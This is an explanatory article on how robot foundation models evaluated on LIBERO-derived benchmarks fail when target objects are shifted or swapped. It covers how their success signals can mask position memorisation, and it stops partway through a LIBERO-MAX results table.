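# Robot foundation models when objects shift slightly: brittle plans and the success signals that hide them

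## What does a robot foundation model do, and where does it learn whether it succeeded?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot, usually an arm with a gripper, across many tasks. Developers start with a network already trained on large collections of images, text or video, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. A user types an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the model turns the instruction and camera images into movements.

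Current models finish nearly every task on the most widely used simulated test. When the task is to put a bowl on a plate, however, the bowl starts in almost the same place each time, and the robot passes as soon as the bowl rests on the plate. A high score therefore may not distinguish a robot that can find the bowl wherever it is from one that has only learned where it usually is. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how these systems produce movements and how success is judged. Most of the evidence comes from simulation.

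### One task, three kinds of system

"Put the bowl on the plate" is a task in LIBERO, the benchmark behind much of that evidence. A robot arm stands at a table with a bowl, a plate and several other objects. A fixed camera and a wrist camera supply the images.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes those images and the instruction, often with the robot's joint state, and outputs motor commands. In LIBERO a command is seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The arm moves, new images arrive, and the model produces more commands until the bowl is on the plate or time runs out. The model never has to write down "pick up, carry, release" or the bowl's coordinates.

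VLAs learn mostly by imitation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, give the basic objective, behavioural cloning, which for a single demonstration comes to

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{t} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};\,T),\; a_t\big)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $o_{\le t}$ is all the robot's sensor readings up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the human took, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from that action. Newer models use other penalties, but the principle is the same. Nothing in the sum refers to the bowl. If the bowl was in nearly the same spot in every recording, "move to the bowl" and "move to that spot" receive nearly the same penalty, so training does little to favour the first. *LaST1.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such shortcuts to an imbalance in the data, which combines rich images with sparse action supervision.

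A world-action model predicts future images of the scene along with its actions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it adapts a video generator and learns from both actions and future frames, whereas a VLA adapts a model of images and text and learns only from actions. For the bowl task, a world-action model might generate a short clip of the gripper closing on the rim, together with the commands meant to produce that motion. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes this as sampling a video $\hat V_k$ and actions $\hat A_k$ jointly, given the current images, the robot's state and the instruction.

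Researchers hope that a network that can forecast how a bowl moves will handle it better. But if someone nudges the bowl after the last camera image, the predicted video frames still show it in the old place. Some of these models don't produce a forecast when they control the robot. LaST1.0, the system of Chen and colleagues, predicts compact features of future wrist-camera views during training, but in use it omits that branch and computes its actions from the current images alone. So a robot running a "world-action model" does not necessarily compare the predicted outcome with what happened.

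In a planner with skills, a language or vision-language model picks a sequence of ready-made skills, or writes code that calls them. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, called SPARK. Its language model writes a behaviour tree, a structured list of steps that can include checks and fallbacks. The steps come from a fixed library of five basic skills (move to a point, move by an offset, grasp, release, wait) and more than thirty specialised ones. For the bowl, the plan is to grasp the bowl, move above the plate and release. The plan contains no coordinates. When a step is about to run, an image-segmentation model finds the pixels that match "bowl", and the software computes a point in space from the centre of that patch, its depth and the camera's calibration.

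### Action chunks and grounding

Most current VLAs and world-action models predict an action chunk, a run of actions that the arm carries out before the model receives another image. In LaST1.0 a chunk has eight steps by default, which last 0.8 seconds at ten commands a second, the rate of that model's training recordings. If the bowl slides after the second action, the remaining six still move the arm toward its old position. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer chunks need fewer calls to the model but delay feedback. A new image allows the model to correct its motion but doesn't guarantee that it will.

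Planners have a similar gap between when the software computes the bowl's position and when the gripper arrives. SPARK looks up the position when each action is due. A planner that locates every object only once, at the start, uses those original positions for the whole task, even if the objects have since moved.

Grounding is the link between an object named in a plan and the robot's estimate of where that object is. A planner with skills stores this estimate as a value that researchers can inspect, such as x, y and z coordinates for "bowl". The value can belong to the wrong object, for instance when two identical bowls are on the table, or it can belong to the right object but be out of date. VLAs and world-action models usually store no such value, so researchers have to infer the grounding from where the arm goes or from the network's internal activity.

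### LIBERO, the benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. It has 130 simulated tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. Most robot papers now use it as a simpler test, training a model on the demonstrations and then counting how many of its attempts succeed.

Four suites of ten tasks make up the usual exam:

- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate. The table holds two identical bowls, and only the location in the instruction ("next to the ramekin") settles which one to take.
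- LIBERO-Object asks for a different grocery item in the basket each time.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes what to do with them. "Put the bowl on the plate" belongs here.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing it.

A text file defines each task. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the robot must put a bowl in a drawer. The bowl starts somewhere in a 5 cm square, the plate starts in another square of the same size 25 cm away, and neither object's orientation varies. Evaluations normally load stored starting states rather than drawing new positions from these squares. There are 50 stored states per task and 2,000 in all, and within a scene they differ only in horizontal position, according to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026).

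*Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, by Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, measures how much the target object's starting position varies in LIBERO's stored files. The positions span about 3 cm on average in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal and about 5 cm in LIBERO-Long. In LIBERO-Object they span at most 1.9 cm, and in six of its ten tasks the target's stored position never changes. The stored coordinates in that suite differ slightly from where objects end up, because some objects start partly inside the floor and the simulator pushes them out before the robot moves. For every task in LIBERO-Goal, one fixed point lies within 2.5 cm of all the target's starting positions. Whether that is close enough for a grasp depends on the object and the controller. Trained models could exploit this regularity, though Allada and colleagues do not claim that they do.

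The simulator decides whether a run succeeded by applying a rule, called a success predicate, to the true object states. For the bowl task, the rule is On(bowl, plate). RoboVerse, a project that rebuilt LIBERO's tasks in its own simulation software and matched the original verdicts on all 130, defines "on" for two objects: the bowl is above the plate, touches it and lines up with it horizontally. The simulator checks the rule after every control step and ends the run as a success the first time it holds (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, *From Reasoning to Action*, 2026). Otherwise the run continues to a limit of 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite (*La-JEPA*, 2026), which often leaves time for a second try.

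Scores on this test have risen close to the maximum. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for five VLAs, drawn from comparisons in *Beyond Which* (2026) and *VLA-Δ* (2026).

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 | *Beyond Which* |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | *VLA-Δ* |
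| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 | *VLA-Δ* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 | *Beyond Which* |
| W³H-VLA (2026) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.9 | *Beyond Which* |

World-action models do equally well. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 runs. General-purpose models without robot training do far worse. When Espinola and colleagues let six of them control the arm directly on LIBERO-10, the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 44 of 100 runs.

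When models score close to 100%, small differences between them mean little. A two-point gap is 40 runs out of 2,000, and some of the remaining failures come from faults in the simulator. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports that a manual review of failed runs found finished tasks that the success predicate had missed, as well as a bowl stuck to a ramekin by a collision bug. Without those two faults, the paper's version of π0.5 would have scored 99.8% on LIBERO-Spatial instead of 98.8%.

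### What makes a plan brittle

A brittle plan is a plan or learned behaviour that works in the tested scene but fails after a change that leaves the task the same and still feasible, such as sliding the bowl 5 cm across the table. Moving the bowl out of the arm's reach does not count because it makes the task impossible, and neither does a new instruction, because it sets a different task. The definition covers VLAs as well as planners, although a VLA's "plan" is only a learned pattern of movement. LIBERO's stored starting states hardly test for brittleness, and scores above 90% can fall sharply when the objects start somewhere else.

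After the bowl has slid, "grasp, carry, release" is still the right sequence, and the robot fails only if it aims the grasp at the old location. To correct the aim, it has to look at the table again. If someone has shut the bowl in a drawer, the sequence itself is wrong because it lacks a step for opening the drawer, so the robot needs a new plan. Grant and colleagues add failures of skill, where the aim and the plan are both right but the fingers slip. They also caution that these causes overlap, and that a failed check shows which step went wrong but not why.

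A success rate counts all of these failures the same way, since in each case the bowl is not on the plate. The arm's path is more informative. If the arm closes its gripper where the bowl used to be, travels to the plate and opens the gripper over it, it has carried out the right sequence for the bowl's old position.

### Four points at which a success signal enters

A system, or the people building it, can get a verdict of success after each step, after each attempt, during practice or training, and in the final score. At each point the verdict can hide a bad aim. It may come from an external success check, such as the success predicate or a human judge, or from a self-check, which the robot makes using its own sensors.

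Some planners receive a step message after each action, a short report on whether the action succeeded. With two identical bowls on the table, the gripper may close on the wrong one. A self-check that measures the gap between the fingers will still pass because they are holding something, so the planner directs the robot to carry the wrong bowl to the plate. A step message computed from the simulator's true object states can hide poor perception by alerting the planner to a missed grasp that the robot's own cameras and sensors failed to reveal. When the robot recovers, its perception seems better than it is.

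After a full attempt, the verdict determines whether the robot tries again. Suppose the arm aims 3 cm to one side and sets the bowl on the table, against the rim of the plate. Using only its own sensors, the robot might judge the task complete and stop. If an external check reports a failure, the robot looks again, lifts the bowl and places it on the plate, and the record shows one success. How much such retries add to published scores has to be measured.

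During training, success signals determine which data a model learns from and which version of it is kept. *La-JEPA* replayed the recorded actions of LIBERO's 2,000 demonstrations from their recorded starting states and kept the 1,777 that ended in success. This is a sensible way to remove broken data, but a replay uses no camera, so success on the bowl task shows only that one series of motions works from one exact layout. Liu and colleagues tested each model every five epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the highest success rate. If the bowl hardly moves between test runs, a version that heads for the usual spot can score highest. Practicing on the tasks later used for evaluation carries the same risk, because a program with a fixed offset that happens to suit the usual layout is kept in every round.

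The final score records only whether a run passed or failed. None of the three conditions for On(bowl, plate) involves the gripper, so a run can pass while the robot is still holding the bowl against the plate. A run can also pass if the bowl sits well off centre, or if the robot dropped it on the way and picked it up again. *Beyond Success* (2025) added new predicates to LIBERO so that the simulator could check whether a bowl was centred and whether the robot had let go of an object too early. The run also ends as soon as the conditions hold, so it passes even if the arm would have knocked the bowl off the plate a second later.

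## What happens when objects are moved before the robot starts?

The bowl's position barely varies across LIBERO's stored starting states, so the obvious test for a brittle plan is to move the bowl farther and rerun the same models. In the experiments below, researchers edit the scene before the robot's first action and then leave it alone. The first camera image shows the new arrangement, so failures can't come from an outdated image or an action chunk already under way, as they can when an object moves during the task.

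### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a LIBERO task as an instruction $l$, a success predicate $G$ and an environment

$$e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the background and lighting, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of objects and $R_0$ is their starting arrangement. An ordinary LIBERO test varies only $R_0$, and only slightly. LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes, of five kinds: it recolours or resizes objects, rearranges them, rewords the instruction, sets a different task, or replaces the background. The position change alters $R_0$ and nothing else. The bowl, the plate, the instruction and the pass rule all stay the same.

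The researchers ran released checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) of OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 runs per task. Scores above 90% on ordinary LIBERO fell to nearly zero when the objects changed position or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of LIBERO-Goal runs after a position change, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

Zhou and colleagues also told a model to put the salad dressing in the basket after the bottle had been replaced with a can of alphabet soup, and the arm reached for the can. When the bottle was removed and not replaced, the arm still went to its usual spot and closed the gripper on air. These are single examples without counts, but they suggest that the models had learned where to reach more than which object to pick up.

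Another experiment slid the target by increasing distances. Success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. The text does not convert these units to centimetres. If they are metres, as in the simulator's own coordinates, the models tolerated much larger moves here than in other experiments, so these results are a poor guide to how far an object can move before a model fails.

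The benchmark's position change is a swap rather than a small shift. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe objects or destinations trading places. A robot that heads for the usual spot will often find a different object there to pick up.

### Position scores in late 2026

The table gives success rates, in per cent, after LIBERO-PRO's position change. It leaves out planners that practise on the tasks or retry after a failure. Grant and colleagues, who built the planner SPARK, took the first three rows from an earlier paper and ran MolmoAct2, a 2026 VLA, themselves. They did not test LIBERO-Long.

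| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Grant and colleagues |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Grant and colleagues |
| π0.5, earlier run | 20 | 17 | 38 | – | Grant and colleagues |
| π0.5, later run | 46.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 9.4 | Chen, Hou and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | Chen, Hou and colleagues |
| MolmoAct2 | 23.0 | 47.2 | 29.0 | – | Grant and colleagues |

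So not every model falls to zero any longer, but none in the table reaches 50% success. On ordinary LIBERO, the two models Chen, Hou and colleagues ran are only about three points apart, with π0.5 averaging 96.3% and GR00T N1.7 93.1%. After the position change, the gap is much wider in every suite.

The averages also don't show that some tasks succeed in every run while others always fail. After the position change, MolmoAct2, which scores 97.2% on ordinary LIBERO, succeeded in every run of one LIBERO-Object task and in none of the runs of two others. Its 29% average in LIBERO-Goal includes one task at 100% and four at 0%.

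*Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figure for a world-action model. The model first learns to predict videos of manipulation from detailed captions, and a smaller network then turns the predictions into actions. After further training for the benchmark, it reached 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO, against 11.0% for the strongest comparison model. This somewhat supports the hope that forecasting helps, but the figure does not separate position changes from the other kinds, so it can't go in the table.

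### Why figures for the same model differ

The two π0.5 rows differ by at most four points on Object and Goal but by more than 26 on Spatial. Several differences between evaluations could produce a gap that large.

The score after the swap depends partly on the checkpoint. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained their own version of π0.5 on the usual demonstrations while keeping its language model fixed. It scored 38.3% on Object after the swap, compared with 18.2% for the official version, in which every part had been trained. Chance in training also affects the score. Across three training runs that differed only in random seed, the Object score had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

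π0.5's reported score on LIBERO-PRO can also depend on which settings are averaged. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports a mean for each suite over changes to objects, positions, wording and task. The object and wording changes are much easier than the other two. On Spatial, the official π0.5 scored 98.0% on each of them, which raised its mean to 73.9% even though it failed more than half the runs with swapped positions. The same data average 58.8% over all four suites, but 30.7% over the six settings that Grant and colleagues use (position and task changes in three suites). The earlier π0.5 run averages 12.8% on those six.

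A fault in the released evaluation code accounts for some of the rest. For reworded instructions and new tasks, the code took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. In the new-task runs, a robot could be told to fetch the soup but scored on whether it fetched the ketchup, so a model that followed its instruction would fail. With the fault corrected, π0.5 scored 53.0% on Spatial's new tasks, up from 1% in the earlier run. The fault doesn't affect position scores, because the instruction stays the same in those tests, so they are the more reliable part of the 2025 result.

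Smaller differences remain. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* uses 20 runs per task instead of 50, so the margin on a score near 40% is about ±7 points instead of ±4, even if every run is independent. Grant and colleagues tested MolmoAct2 on starting positions that differ from the official ones by 0.8 to 3.4 cm, which could affect its score because the model may depend on exact positions.

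### LIBERO-Plus and the question of distance

A second benchmark from October 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), seems to show milder effects. It applied seven kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three of the ten models tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, retrained version of OpenVLA that also uses the wrist camera.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
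|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise and blur | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

Moving the camera or the arm lowers scores the most. π0 loses about 24 points when the object layout changes, but it scored zero when LIBERO-PRO changed the objects' positions.

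Much of the gap arises because the layout score combines tests that add unrelated objects to the table with tests that move or turn the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, extra objects barely affected π0 and four other models, while moving the target caused a significant drop in performance. A model that fails when the target moves can therefore still get a fairly high layout score if it handles extra objects well.

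The benchmarks also move objects in different ways. LIBERO-Plus shifts and rotates the target but preserves the relations that identify it, so a bowl described as next to the cookie box stays next to it. LIBERO-PRO's swap can put a different object where the target always stood during training.

Distance probably matters as well, though it was measured for only one side of the comparison. For each swapped starting state, Chen, Hou and colleagues found the closest layout among the demonstrations of the same task, using the horizontal distance averaged over every object and fixture. The median distance was 6.6 cm in Spatial, 6.4 cm in Object, 11.3 cm in Goal and 13.9 cm in Long. In ordinary LIBERO tests, 90% of starting states lie within 0.3 to 1.7 cm of a demonstration, depending on the suite.

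Those averages include objects that did not move. If two of seven objects swap places and the average is 6.4 cm, each of the two has moved about 22 cm. LIBERO-Plus specifies its camera changes in degrees but gives no range in centimetres for how far it moves target objects. Its objects plausibly move less, but the published description does not establish this.

To build LIBERO-Plus, however, Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most models solved, which left 10,030. This should make the benchmark harder, and it did lower the layout scores slightly, to 68.9% for π0 and 74.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

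They also tried to fix the weakness by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its layout score rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. But the new training scenes contained extra objects and no moved targets, because the automatically generated motions were unreliable once the target had moved. The improvement may therefore come largely from handling clutter better.

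### Robustness to other changes

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) allows a rough check of whether models that withstand noise, clutter and odd wording also cope with moved objects. It tests seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, from motion blur to delayed commands, each at three strengths. Each model makes 200 undisturbed runs and 13,200 disturbed ones on the same tasks and starting states.

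The disturbances change the order of the models. AVA-VLA scored 95.0% undisturbed and CogACT 94.0%, but with disturbances CogACT led by 58.3% to 49.7%. The one-point undisturbed lead amounts to two runs out of 200, so it is fairer to call the undisturbed ranking inconclusive than wrong.

None of the 22 disturbances moves the task's own objects. Only two change the physical scene, one by adding unrelated objects and the other by changing how heavy and slippery things are. Models keep more of their success under these two than under most of the others. Noise in the robot's reported hand position, with a standard deviation of 1 to 5 cm, does far more harm, leaving models with an average of only 39% of their undisturbed success rate.

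GR00T N1.7's results show why such a benchmark can't replace a position test. The model scored 57.4% under LIBERO-MOR's disturbances, close to π0.5's 62.7%. After LIBERO-PRO's swaps, it scored at most 2.2% in any suite, while π0.5 scored between 9.4% and 46.6%.

### What the models do instead of the task

A low score does not show whether the arm moved aimlessly or competently carried out some other task. Chen, Hou and colleagues recorded 381 runs of the official π0.5 in altered tasks, and an annotator compared each video with the behaviour from the original task, the behaviour the altered task required and the other tasks in the training data.

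In 264 runs, or 69%, the arm followed a familiar behaviour: 200 repeated the original task, 59 carried out another task from training, and 5 combined parts of different tasks. In another 101 runs, the arm did what the altered task required, or nearly did. In the remaining 16, it behaved incoherently. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

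Most of the 381 runs changed the instruction, so the 69% does not measure how π0.5 handles moved objects. The LIBERO-Object runs are the relevant ones, because the researchers kept the instruction and changed only the scene. They swapped the target with another object, shifted it by 10 cm, or did both.

| Change to the scene | Runs | Original behaviour | Another task's behaviour | Correct or nearly so | No coherent behaviour |
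|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Target shifted by 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Swapped, then shifted by 10 cm | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the test shown in the last row, the researchers put another object in the target's usual place and then slid it 10 cm. In all nine runs the arm went to the wrong object's new position and picked it up. An arm replaying stored coordinates would have reached for the usual spot, and one that recognised the named item would have gone elsewhere. π0.5 apparently selects its target by rough location and then uses the camera to home in on whatever is there.

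This refines the 2025 account, in which the arm returns to a memorised point, but it may not hold for other models. GR00T N1.7 did what was required in only 11 of the 69 LIBERO-Object runs, so it followed the shifted object in at most 11 of 30 runs, compared with 25 for π0.5.

The instruction also has some influence on the motion, though not always as intended. Zhou and colleagues found that a string of nonsense letters produced nearly the same motion as the real instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, however, altered instructions often made π0.5 carry out one of the other nine tasks it had been trained on. This may be because only the words distinguish the tasks in LIBERO-Goal, whereas in the other suites a model can infer the motion from the image alone.

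Chen, Hou and colleagues explain the behaviour by contrasting two idealised policies:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ is the scene and $\ell$ is the instruction. The grounded policy identifies the object the instruction refers to, $r(\ell)$, locates it in the scene using $g$, and acts on the result. The lookup policy finds the training instruction most similar to the current one, $k(\ell)$, and produces the motion that went with it. Both policies fit narrow demonstrations equally well, just as "move to the bowl" and "move to that spot" do. π0.5 chooses its target much as a lookup policy would, but it is not a pure lookup policy because it adjusts to what the camera shows.

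An intervention inside the network supports this account. π0.5 computes its actions from an internal summary of the image and instruction. For 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks, the researchers replaced one task's summary with the other's. The arm finished closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 control runs. It never completed the other task. This is unsurprising because the substituted summary came from that task's opening image and did not update as the arm moved, so it could not guide a grasp.

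If narrow demonstrations are the cause, adding demonstrations in different places should help, but adding more of the same should not. Chen, Hou and colleagues tested both. When they increased the original LIBERO demonstrations from a quarter of the set to the full set, every swap score was still at least 34 points below the ordinary one. They then added mirrored scenes, in which the same instruction requires a reach in another direction, and trained on each original together with its mirrored partner. This raised the average swap score from 36% to 59%.

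The mirrored scenes had to look different as well as require different actions. In LIBERO-Object, a front-to-back mirror left the main objects in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary test fell from 94% to 24%. A physical arm trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 runs at new positions. With the same number of demonstrations spread over four layouts, and with the paired training, it succeeded in 35. This is the most direct evidence for memorised positions, because the number of demonstrations stayed constant while their variety changed.

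### Can π0.5 follow an object that has shifted by 10 cm?

The 25 good runs out of 30 appear to contradict a result from Grant and colleagues, who also shifted the target in LIBERO-Object before π0.5 received its first image. In their experiment, π0.5 succeeded in 42 of 45 runs without a shift, 5 of 15 after a 5 cm shift, and 1 of 15 after a 10 cm shift. The two results at 10 cm are too far apart to be chance, but the experiments differ in several ways.

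| | Chen, Hou and colleagues | Grant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | LIBERO-Object, 30 runs | Three LIBERO-Object tasks, five starting states each |
| Checkpoint | Official π0.5, trained on all four suites | A π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO |
| Direction of the shift | Not stated | One of eight compass directions, set by a fixed schedule |
| What counts as success | An annotator judges that the arm did what the new scene required, at least approximately | The simulator's success predicate |

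The last row probably matters most. Suppose the arm travels to the shifted bottle, closes its fingers a centimetre to one side and knocks the bottle over. An annotator could reasonably label that run as nearly correct, since the arm went to the right place. The success predicate would record a failure because the bottle never reached the basket. Chen, Hou and colleagues state that their labels describe behaviour and do not replace the simulator's success result.

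The choice of tasks could add to the gap. MolmoAct2's scores on individual LIBERO-Object tasks ranged from 0 to 100% after a position change, so the average score on three tasks can be very different from the average on ten. Scene selection may also have had an effect. Chen, Hou and colleagues adjusted or dropped some of their altered scenes by hand to keep them feasible, whereas a fixed schedule of directions might push a bottle against its neighbour. The checkpoint is a less likely cause, since both versions did well when nothing had moved.

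Grant and colleagues attribute the failures they observed to the object lying outside the range of positions in training. Their explanation is compatible with the other study if π0.5 can steer toward an object in an unfamiliar place but often can't complete the grasp and placement from there. Nobody has yet tested this directly. A test would require one set of runs with shifted objects, scored both by where the arm went and by whether the object ended up in the basket.

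## What happens when an object moves a few centimetres during the task?

If someone nudges the bowl while the arm is reaching for it, the arm has to abandon a movement it has started, and part of that movement may already be queued in an action chunk. Four benchmarks from 2026 test this in LIBERO's simulated scenes. They differ mainly in how far the object moves, when it moves and whether it stops.

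### Moves of 2, 5 and 10 cm

Grant and colleagues built LIBERO-Displace to vary how far the object moves. The test shifts the target object across the table by 0, 2, 5 or 10 cm at one of three moments: after planning but before the arm starts, halfway through the first approach, or just before the gripper closes. The task and trial number determine which of eight compass directions the object moves in, so every system gets the same moves.

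The object either jumps to its new place in a single simulator step or slides there over 40 steps. At 20 steps a second, a common control rate in LIBERO, the slide lasts two seconds, so an object that slides 10 cm moves at 5 cm/s.

Grant and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0.5 only with jumps, and tested a scripted program with both kinds of object movement. The program uses no language model, and the version shown here has no checks. It moves to the object, grasps it, lifts it 20 cm, moves to the basket and lets go. The table gives successes out of 45 runs, one for each combination of three LIBERO-Object tasks, three moments and five starting states.

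| System | Kind of move | 0 cm | 2 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Jump | 39 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Jump | 42 | 38 | 17 | 5 |
| Scripted program | Jump | 27 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Scripted program | Slide | 33 | 26 | 7 | 1 |

All of them succeed much more often when the object moves 2 cm than when it moves 5 cm, and almost never at 10 cm. The program shows the same decline in a larger set of runs with sliding objects on all ten LIBERO-Object tasks. It succeeds in 117 of 150 runs when the object doesn't move, 87 at 2 cm, 14 at 5 cm and 3 at 10 cm. With recovery methods switched on, the same program still succeeds in 30 of 45 runs after a 10 cm slide, so the tasks usually remain feasible.

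Small differences in the table mean little, since the program had 27 successes in one set of 0 cm runs and 33 in the other, though nothing moved in either. The program did slightly better with slides than with jumps at every distance, including zero, although Grant and colleagues describe sliding as the more difficult case.

### Why the gripper absorbs 2 cm but not 5 cm

Grant and colleagues attribute the tolerance at 2 cm to the gripper, which can often still close around an object that has moved that far. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the open fingers are $W$ apart, the object is $w$ wide, and the arm aims at the object's old centre. If the object has moved a distance $d$ at an angle $\theta$ to the line along which the fingers close, it still fits between them when

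$$d\,|\cos\theta| < \frac{W-w}{2}$$

With fingers 8 cm apart and a carton 3 cm wide, there is 2.5 cm of clearance on each side. A 2 cm move in any direction stays within that clearance. One finger touches the carton first and pushes it toward the other, so the grasp can succeed without the robot correcting its aim.

If the fingers close along one of the compass axes, a 5 cm move exceeds the margin in six of the eight directions. A finger then comes down on the carton, or the gripper closes beside it. In the other two directions, the carton moves parallel to the finger pads, and the grasp works only if the carton is long enough to remain partly between them.

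The scripted program measures this margin most directly, because it doesn't correct its aim after the object jumps. It succeeded 27 times when the object stayed still, 21 times when it jumped 2 cm, and once when it jumped 5 cm.

The gripper can't explain all of the VLA results. When the object moved 2 cm, OpenVLA had 14 fewer successes than in its control runs, while π0.5 had four fewer. At 5 cm, π0.5 still succeeded 17 times, so it must sometimes have steered toward the new position. Grant and colleagues attribute π0.5's tolerance at 2 cm to its action chunks but did not test that explanation. π0.5's wrist camera, which the original OpenVLA lacks, is at least as plausible a reason.

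For a VLA, the earliest of the three moments is before the start. When the object was moved then, π0.5 succeeded in 5 out of 15 runs at 5 cm and 1 out of 15 at 10 cm, as discussed earlier. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 12 out of 30 and 4 out of 30 for the two later moments. Moving the object during the reach therefore did no more visible harm than moving it beforehand. Most of the loss at these distances seems to come from the new position itself, although so few runs could easily miss a moderate effect of timing.

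### LIBERO-MAX: the same run with and without one change

Two runs of a model can differ before anything in the scene changes. One may approach the bowl from the left and the other from above, so the second may fail for reasons unrelated to the object's move. Zhang and colleagues designed LIBERO-MAX to remove that difference. They run a model once without interference and record its actions. Then they restore the starting state, replay the recorded actions up to a trigger point, make one change to the scene and let the model continue.

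The trigger is the moment when the robot's hand first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. The evaluator then makes one of eight changes and does not reverse it:

- It moves the target object.
- It moves the destination, such as the plate.
- It shifts the camera.
- It changes the lighting.
- It adds noise to the images and covers part of them.
- It changes the colours of the scene.
- It puts five unrelated objects on the table.
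- It places an obstacle where the arm approaches.

Each model gets 1,000 pairs of runs per change, or 8,000 in total. The starting scenes come from LIBERO-Plus (5,600) and LIBERO-PRO (2,400), so many already differ from the training scenes before the change is added. That is why the best models here start near 80% instead of 97%.

Each pair has one of four outcomes. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs in which both runs succeed, $n_{10}$ the number in which only the unchanged run succeeds, and $n_{01}$ the number in which only the changed run succeeds. With $N$ pairs, the average change in success $\Delta$ and the conditional regression $R$ are

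$$\Delta = \frac{n_{01}-n_{10}}{N}, \qquad R = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}$$

Conditional regression is thus the share of runs that succeed without a change and fail when the change is added.

The next table covers all fourteen models: eight VLAs, five world-action models, and VLA-JEPA, a VLA trained partly by prediction. The first two number columns give success rates in per cent, and the conditional regression is calculated from the published counts. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in success when the evaluator moves the target or the destination.

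| Model | Kind | Unchanged | Changed | Conditional regression (%) | Target moved | Destination moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 80.3 | 66.9 | 20.8 | −32.0 | −21.1 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 79.7 | 65.7 | 21.6 | −34.6 | −13.8 |
| DM0.5 | VLA | 79.8 | 62.1 | 25.5 | −39.9 | −22.7 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 70.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | −44.0 | −31.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 69.3 | 50.0 | 33.7 | −52.5 | −37.5 |
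| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 64.3 | 43.2 | 37.1 | −42.1 | −25.1 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | 43.3 | −52.3 | −52.4 |
| SmolVLA | VLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | 56.1 | −23.9 | −18.6 |
| VLA-JEPA | Predictive VLA | 73.5 | 54.3 | 30.0 | −40.7 | −26.6 |
| Cosmos-Policy | World-action | 77.4 | 59.3 | 25.8 | −47.5 | −24.1 |
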